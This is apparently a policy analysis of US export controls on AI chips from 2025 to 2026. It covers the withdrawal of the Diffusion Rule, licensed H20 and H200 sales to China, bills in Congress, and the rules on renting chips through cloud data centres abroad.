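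Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and that it covered technology already common in gaming computers. The complaint about gaming was weak, because the rule let companies sell consumer chips without a licence in most of the world. Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that the rule would give much of the global market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft was willing to keep the security standards but asked the Trump administration to drop the quotas for the middle group.

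Whether buyers would have turned to China depends partly on how many good chips China could have exported, and on whether they would have accepted an American cloud company's data centre in place of their own. The quotas still allowed American companies to meet much of the demand, so the risk of losing customers was probably greatest where governments insisted on local ownership.

The European Commission complained that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. Only ten of the 27 were exempt allies, even though the EU is a single market. Poland, a NATO member, had the same quota as countries with no American alliance. Unlike CoCom's members, these governments had no vote on the limits.

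### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, so the quotas were never tested in practice. Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to the research firm Kharon, it also said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

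Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. They covered chips used to train AI models, diversion, and the risk of breaking American rules by using advanced Chinese chips.

The department promised a simpler replacement, but it took much longer than expected. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

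Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the Commerce Department could set the rule aside by press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that the announcement only described how it would use its discretion.

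The delay also caused confusion about exports to Chinese companies abroad. Since 2023 exporters had needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries with advanced chips. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had replaced this requirement with the worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could wonder whether they still needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Germany, for example. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

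BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that BIS kept. One is a licence exception for manufacturing, which lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive AI chips to develop, make or store products, but not to train models. A server factory can use the exception if its products are for customers outside those countries, and it must keep count of the chips that enter and leave.

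The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Before 2025, this version of the rule covered chips going to certain countries or to companies based in them. Now a foreign-made AI chip that depends on American technology falls under the EAR wherever it is going. Most such sales still need no licence, but BIS can require one even for a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Malaysia.

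## Selling AI chips to China again: the H20 and the H200

A month before the Trump administration dropped the worldwide quotas, it tightened the controls on China. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay just under the 2023 limits. By August the administration had reversed the licence requirement in a trade deal and asked for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to let China buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

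### The H20 and the magnets

The April requirement came in a letter to Nvidia instead of a published rule. It covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, neither of which the 2023 rule measured. Officials said they imposed it because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Nvidia had made the H20 for China and had few other customers for it. The company first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and eventually wrote down $4.5 billion. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived and could not deliver another $2.5 billion afterwards.

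The United States and China were then in a tariff war. On 4 April China had begun to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines need such magnets, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Within two months some car factories abroad had run out of magnets and stopped production. Washington retaliated by blocking sales of chip design software to China, then lifted that restriction in early July after talks in London.

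In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets. The H20 was still as useful in a supercomputer as it had been in April, so either officials had never thought the risk very serious, or they thought getting the magnets justified it.

### Fifteen per cent of revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

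The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to implement the arrangement. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

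The sales brought in very little revenue because Beijing discouraged them. Lutnick had said on television that the United States should sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and Chinese leaders reportedly found this insulting. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. The regulator cited proposals in Congress to put location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

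Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told the largest internet firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, roughly 1 per cent of H20 sales in the quarter before the ban took full effect. A 15 per cent share of the $50 million would be $7.5 million.

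### The subsidiaries rule and the October truce

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS added the organisations' stakes together, so two listed firms with 25 per cent each were enough. The rule restricted thousands of firms at once, some of them in allied countries. One was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars, whose Chinese owner was already on the list.

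Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls that closely resembled American ones. Some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The usual threshold in the American de minimis rule is 25 per cent. China also claimed control over some goods that foreign firms made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the United States does with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would review supplies for advanced chipmaking case by case, so Beijing could have held up the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

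Trump threatened to add tariffs of 100 per cent. On 30 October he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year. China kept its April controls on the first seven elements but promised to make licences easier to get.

BIS wrote the subsidiaries rule to fix an old weakness in the Entity List that was unrelated to minerals, but the government suspended it to maintain the supply of rare earths. BIS has since extended the suspension by only two months, which keeps the rule available as a threat in further talks.

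### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 per cent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the decision followed the summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

This time the government collected its share through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the new terms the chips had to enter the United States, where Nvidia paid a 25 per cent import tariff, before going to China. The President has wide powers to impose import tariffs on national security grounds, so a tariff is easier to defend in court than a share of export revenue, though the economic effect is much the same.

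The BIS rule of January 2026 set the other terms. Officials would review licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and it reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is also below both, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both, at about 36,000 and 8,000 gigabytes a second.

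An exporter also had to show that:

- the chip was on sale in the United States, and Chinese orders would not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them
- the total TPP of that chip shipped to China would be no more than half of what American customers had received
- an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips to confirm their performance
- the buyer had security procedures, checked its own customers and would not put the chips to military use

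The testing requirement guards against manufacturers understating a chip's speed. It also provides a reason to route chips made in Taiwan through American customs, where the government can collect the tariff.

The volume cap does more for American customers than for security. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. That is ten times the number of H100s the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a friendly country such as Poland over three years. The cap also rises with American sales, regardless of what China does with its chips. The fourth condition resembles the security safeguard plans of the 1990s and, like them, depends heavily on the buyer's honesty.

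### What Washington licensed and Beijing accepted

By May 2026 the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, about a million in all. Few arrived because China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped only a very small quantity under the licences. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also describes deliveries as negligible, even as more buyers received licences.

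Beijing softened its position slightly that month. Officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, according to press reports cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The total might be under 200,000. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models).

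In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their remaining allowance outside the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware says Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run that many. At the end of the month, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected no data centre revenue from China.

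Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that licensed chip sales to China had reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If Nvidia passed on none of the tariff and paid it on the full price, the US government would have received about $600 million. But Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to ship more.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia can't have counted most of them in its quarterly sales, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price.

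Kress did not explain why Nvidia had stopped. Beijing's refusals are an obvious reason, but the company also faced political pressure at home. Huang had resigned the week before over allegations that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's sales to China came under closer scrutiny as a result.

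### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies will use other chips if they can't get American ones, and that the United States is better off if they use American chips and keep relying on Nvidia's CUDA software. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

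The sales record weakens this argument, mainly because the argument assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent. Beijing allowed in a few H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and tried to reserve inference for its own manufacturers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Chinese chips dominated that market by August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

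American policy probably contributed to this. A supplier gains influence from a customer's dependence only if it might cut the customer off, and the H20 letter showed that Washington would do so without warning. Lutnick then said on television that dependence was the aim. After that, Beijing had good reason to expect another sudden cutoff.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October 2026, unofficial dealers in the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's quarterly sales of licensed chips to China. If Beijing lets the cards in, Chinese programmers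 will go on using CUDA for years without Washington having to license the H200. The orders are some evidence that Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia, but not that selling them better chips is necessary to maintain that dependence.

NVIDIA does not need Chinese sales to pay for its research, which weakens the claim that they fund American research. In the quarter when it sold China $2.4 billion of H200s, NVIDIA reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, so those sales were about 2 per cent of the total. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. Revenue from Chinese customers may matter more to Chinese chipmakers, which are smaller and need to catch up.

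### Is computing power what China lacks most?

Opponents reply that China has plenty of engineers and electricity but too few good AI chips, because export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many it can make. They argue that each H200 sold eases the shortage that most constrains Chinese AI companies, and that no amount of revenue makes up for that.

Prices in the unofficial market support the claim of a shortage. Buyers would be unlikely to pay three times as much for an ageing chip if Chinese chips did the same work. Servers with Blackwell chips, which China cannot buy legally, cost more than 20 million yuan. Even modest deliveries can matter. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H200s would take a little under ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that.

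However, Beijing's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view that computing power outweighs everything else. Chinese officials turned away hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies wanted. They may have misjudged the consequences, but they evidently preferred a shortage now to reliance on American suppliers later. The permitted graphics cards also provide computing power, so refusing H200s does not leave Chinese companies without Nvidia hardware.

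So far, Beijing has done more than Washington to limit the damage that opponents feared. The licences allowed up to a million chips, but mainland companies seem to have received only tens of thousands. The chips in Hong Kong remain a risk, however, because they have already crossed the border where American officials could most easily have stopped them. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China under its export controls since 2020. If Beijing changes its mind, China could gain the equivalent of twelve Diffusion Rule quotas fairly quickly.

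The arguments for and against sales both depend on how many chips China buys, and Beijing has kept purchases too low to test either argument fully. The evidence so far counts more against the case for selling, because that case relied on Chinese purchases and China mostly refused to buy.

### Bills to limit the sales

Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text in early December, just before Trump's H200 announcement. BIS put a weaker form of this requirement into its January rule.

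In July 2026 lawmakers moved three other measures into the next defence bill. One was the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The other two concern chips:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. An earlier version would also have let Congress block individual chip sales, as it can with large arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, so that officials could detect diversion. This is the kind of proposal that China's regulator cited when it accused Nvidia of building in backdoors, so the law might make Beijing even less willing to accept American chips.

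A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with renting chips over a network.

Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften them (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Trump to promise to exclude Huang from the negotiations with China. Senate Democrats pressed the president again when he met Xi in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

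Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. He agreed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The negotiated text contains all three measures. It was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Members of both parties support the new controls, and Congress was on course to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

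The bill's Blackwell ban would stop the president from offering China a chip of that class in trade talks for at least 18 months. Trump had said in August 2025 that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review, so Nvidia could resume shipping it if Washington kept issuing licences and Beijing let the chips in.

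## Why renting a computer was not an export, 2009 to 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips may still be able to rent them. For seventeen years, customers could generally use a computer over a network without an export licence, even if it would have been illegal to ship them the machine. This position dates from a letter BIS sent to one company in January 2009, long before there were any controls on AI chips.

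### Five questions from one company

In October 2008 the company asked how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, which let customers run programs on someone else's computers over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on 13 January with an advisory opinion, an official interpretation of how the rules apply to the facts one company has described.

The company first asked whether the EAR covered the service. BIS said no, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If an engineer in Brazil runs her own program on a server in Virginia, for example, nobody has exported the server, because it stays in Virginia. But if the provider emails her an unpublished manual on how to use the system, that is an export, because the manual is technology.

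Weapons were an exception. Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly help to make or use missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS held that this rule covered cloud computing even though the EAR otherwise did not. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a provider could break the rule without being certain. But the company had told BIS that it could not see which programs its customers ran, and BIS did not tell it to look. A provider that knew nothing about a customer's work was unlikely to break the rule.

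The company also asked who was responsible when a customer downloaded the results. BIS answered that the provider was not the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit. But the EAR defined an exporter as someone in the United States, so a customer abroad could not be the exporter either. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) read the opinion as leaving compliance largely to the user. That worked for an American user, but when the user was foreign, the opinion seems to have left nobody responsible unless the provider was acting as the user's agent.

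The fourth question concerned an existing ban on remote use. An exception let exporters ship many fast computers without a licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get physical or "computational" access to them. BIS had attached similar conditions to supercomputer licences since the 1990s. The company argued that the ban could not work in a cloud, where software sends each job to whichever machines are free and nobody can tell whether a particular user has used a particular computer.

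BIS agreed. It said the ban was meant for individual systems whose users could be identified, and that applying it to a pool would also restrict machines that had never been subject to it. For example, if an Italian provider received one American computer under the exception and rented it out by itself, the provider had to keep Iranian users off. If it put the same computer into a pool of a hundred and could not tell which machine each user reached, the ban no longer applied, even though pooling made the computer no less useful to an Iranian scientist, and probably more useful.

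BIS also said that providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. They had to consider a customer's location only if they already knew that the customer was involved in missile work.

The opinion applied only to the facts in the company's letter, which described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on their own data. A strict reader could have argued that the opinion did not cover a customer who wrote new code to train an AI model. But the letter also described customers running applications the provider could not see, and the industry treated the opinion as a general rule.

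### Administrators and online software

In January 2011 BIS issued a second opinion, on cloud companies that employ foreign administrators in the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee normally counts as a deemed export. BIS decided that a cloud company did not need a licence if a foreign administrator saw a customer's controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data.

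In *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, the engineer John Villasenor (2011) explained that a deemed export may well take place when a foreign citizen working for a cloud provider obtains a customer's controlled technology. If the provider is not the exporter, only the customer can be, yet contracts generally did not specify whom the provider employed. Villasenor also described an American company that might be breaking export law every day without knowing it, because its provider moves work to European servers during busy hours.

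A company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about an online store where customers use programs on the provider's servers without downloading them. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that this was not an export of software. Even a foreign government could use certain encryption programs on an American server without a licence, although the rules restricted sending it a copy. In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with letting online software grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer interaction as a possible export.

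All three opinions define an export as the movement of something. This is a reasonable way to control information, because a foreign government that downloads a program can keep and copy it. It is less suited to computing power, which customers can use in full while only their own data crosses a border.

### The chips INF Tech could rent

The gap mattered much more after October 2022, when American officials began refusing to license fast AI chips for China. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes the case and says such rentals were legal at the time.

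Under the headquarters test of 2023, INF Tech had little chance of buying the chips, whether for Shanghai or for a data centre of its own in Indonesia. But an Indonesian operator could buy them and rent them to INF Tech, and neither step required a licence.

If each of the 2,300 chips matches the B200, at about 36,000 TPP, they total roughly 83 million TPP. That equals about 5,200 H100s and is about seven times the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule starts to require a licence. Each chip is also more than twice as fast as the H200s that Washington has licensed for China.

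Tan probably underestimates what 2,300 chips can do, as Tan thinks they are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would take about eight weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Anthropic now recommends regulating models, and about eighteen months to perform 10²⁶. According to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

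INF Tech was a small customer compared with Tencent, which agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the research institute IAPS estimates that rented chips could add about 60 per cent to China's supply of advanced AI computing power in 2026.

### From a request for comments to guidance

When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, it said China might use rented computing power to undermine them. It asked cloud companies how they could tell that a customer was training a powerful AI model with military uses, and what new rules would cost them, but it did not propose any.

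In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect and verify customers' names, addresses and payment details, find out who really owned the accounts, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks.

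The proposal grew out of a January 2021 order by President Trump on foreign hackers who rented American servers, and President Biden added the requirement to report AI training in October 2023. It relied on emergency economic powers rather than export control law. A Chinese company could have identified itself and kept renting unless the department took further action against it. Providers like the Indonesian operator that served INF Tech would have been outside the rule unless they were reselling an American company's service. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office, and on his first day back, Trump cancelled the order behind the AI reporting requirement.

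The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited some rentals, but BIS never enforced it. On 13 May, the day it announced this, it also published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), describing it as an update to the earlier advisory opinions. Crowell & Moring count three situations in which the statement says a licence may be necessary:

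- A supplier sends AI chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train a model for a company based in China or another country under an arms embargo.
- A cloud provider starts using chips it already owns for that purpose, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer.
- An American provides support or services for the training.

In every case the person must know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Being aware of a high probability is enough, according to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*.

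The guidance applied the weapons exception of 2009 to AI training and added military intelligence. Its second situation also offered a way around the old problem that renting moves no hardware, because a change in what a machine is used for can count as an in-country transfer. But a provider could still rent to INF Tech, whose stated work was in finance and science, unless something suggested a military purpose. BIS now expected cloud companies to separate civilian customers from military ones, although it had justified refusing chips to all Chinese buyers on the grounds that officials could not do so.

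### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress wanted to change the law itself. The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler of New York introduced a new version in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

The bill would let BIS regulate remote access, as it already does exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would not ban anything by itself. BIS would still have to decide which machines, customers and uses needed a licence, and how to review applications.

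Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, a Republican and a Democrat, had introduced a narrower bill in December 2025. The two texts differ considerably:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
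| By what means | Any network connection | Rented servers, processors and storage |

Not all House members seemed clear about whom the bill covered. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), one of its cosponsors told the House that it covered people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text under debate covers all foreigners. It does require the Commerce Secretary to find that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. It also extends to negligent access, so a company could face civil penalties for something it should have noticed. Criminal cases would need the same proof of intent as before.

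IAPS considers the Senate text too narrow. The text covers a company that rents bare servers and installs its own training software, but not one that trains the same model through a managed service where the provider runs the machines. IAPS wants senators to include such services.

The House text is broad enough to cover finished software on a provider's servers, including AI models. Whether export controls cover remote use of such models is already a practical question. The Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter referred to sending or taking the models out of the country. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, a foreigner who only types questions into a model on an American server has not received any software, but Anthropic shut off access anyway. IAPS infers that the company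 read the letter as covering remote use, and is unsure whether current law allows a licence requirement for such use.

The Senate had not voted on the bill by 30 July 2026. In *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the law firm Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of passing and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. It was not among the three chip measures reported in the defence bill's December text.

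BIS used its existing power over chip shipments to write the rule of November 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule greatly narrows the 2009 position without overturning it entirely. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

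### Is renting a chip as good as owning it?

Supporters of the Act argue mainly for consistency. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Nvidia's Jensen Huang came close to accepting the argument's factual premise. According to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026), he told senators on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But he called remote access "a feature" of the earlier policy, not a loophole.

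An army cannot rely on rented chips for everything, because a drone or a missile battery needs a computer that works when the network is down. A renter also cannot resell the chips or take them apart. But for training a large model, analysing intelligence or designing a weapon, rented chips do the same calculations as owned ones. Since 2022 BIS has defended its refusals largely by pointing to these uses, so the case for treating rental more lightly has to rest on something other than the chips' usefulness. Its defenders claim that the United States can cut off access and watch what customers do, and that strict rules would send customers to foreign providers.

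### Cutting off access

A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, but American officials cannot get a chip back once Nvidia has delivered it to Shenzhen. Defenders of renting therefore see little harm in allowing it while Chinese AI seems manageable, since the government could stop it quickly if Chinese AI became more dangerous. Tan adds that the government can use the threat of a cutoff only once, and that acting too early would give it up for a small gain.

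However, a customer who has finished training a model can download it and keep running it on other chips, including Chinese ones, after the account is closed. A cutoff would do more harm to a company that rents chips to serve its users, because it needs the chips every day. This argument is therefore stronger for running models than for training them, and BIS was most worried about training.

The United States also needs the legal power to order a cutoff. When McCormick introduced the Senate bill, he said BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote training. Tan finds that BIS could attach conditions to chips going abroad but had few tools for data centres in the United States, because selling chips to an American company at home is not an export. Cutting off access to chips already abroad would also be difficult, because Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast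 Asia for five to seven years and the operators have good reason to honour those contracts.

The argument supports passing the Remote Access Security Act and then waiting to use it. Tan notes that merely having the authority could strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. Unlimited renting may weaken it, because Beijing has less reason to make concessions for H200s when Chinese companies can use Blackwells abroad. Opponents reply that new limits could provoke China to restrict rare earths again, as it did after the subsidiaries rule of September 2025.

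### What a provider can see

A cloud provider controls the machines its customers use, whereas US officials cannot monitor a computer in a Chinese company's building. American surveillance law also lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. If Chinese developers train their models on American servers, US intelligence agencies may learn how capable those models are.

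Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it had no view of customers' programs. Tan believes that providers are technically able to look, but that doing so would make their service less attractive to the many customers with trade secrets.

A provider has to know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them. From this it can estimate the number of operations and notice a large training run. It usually cannot tell whether the model is for a bank or an army, and the developer may not have decided. Rules based on the amount of computing power used are therefore much more practical than rules like the May 2025 guidance, which depend on what the computing power is used for.

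Customers can also hide how much computing they rent by dividing the work among several providers or renting through shell companies. If a developer rents 2,000 chips from each of five providers, each time under a different company's name, none of the providers can see that it controls all 10,000. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill might help to connect such accounts, but only if a provider becomes suspicious and chooses to report.

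The larger problem is that American agencies have less legal and practical reach over data centres in other countries. Tan suspects that Chinese companies choose those countries for this reason. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that only about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips is through data centres in the United States.

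Outsiders know little even about rentals within the United States. The centre thinks that ByteDance accounts for most of the American share, with the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, but the estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than Chinese AI development. The government may have better figures, but nobody has shown publicly that it learns enough from these rentals to justify them.

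### Customers who might go elsewhere

If American cloud companies had to vet every foreign customer, some customers would prefer a provider that asked fewer questions. American companies would lose the revenue, and the government would lose its already limited view of those customers. This is a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, which put most of the burden on American providers.

That objection is weaker against rules that follow the chips. The Indonesian and Japanese providers that serve Chinese companies also use Nvidia hardware, which falls under American jurisdiction wherever it goes. Customers can avoid such rules only by finding a provider with good non-American chips, and in May 2026 Tan described a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the estimate of China's remote access, said of American chips, "It's still the best thing they can get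 their hands on."

The shortage may not last. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could lead data centres in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips once they are available, and perhaps to adopt Chinese technical standards too. The region's market for data centre space may grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Tan recommends keeping the rules simple and limiting them to large customers, and the risk of losing this market is a good reason to do so. It does not do much to justify letting Chinese companies rent without limit, since the operators who would lose most from a ban are those that depend on Chinese customers.

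Chinese customers can also rent from data centres in the United States. Tan argued that Congress should close the foreign and American routes together, because closing only the foreign one would encourage Chinese companies to use the American one. In November 2026 BIS restricted only the foreign route. If Chinese companies switched to American data centres, more of their AI work would run where the United States can most easily watch it and cut it off, provided Congress gives BIS the power to do so. But the companies know this, and may use American data centres only for work they don't mind Washington seeing.

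## The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the foreign data centres where Chinese companies had been renting chips they could not buy. It acted during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials had been investigating for two years. Before the rule was issued, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

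### Megaspeed

The most reliable facts about Megaspeed come from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 17 November, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but no charges had become public by 24 November.

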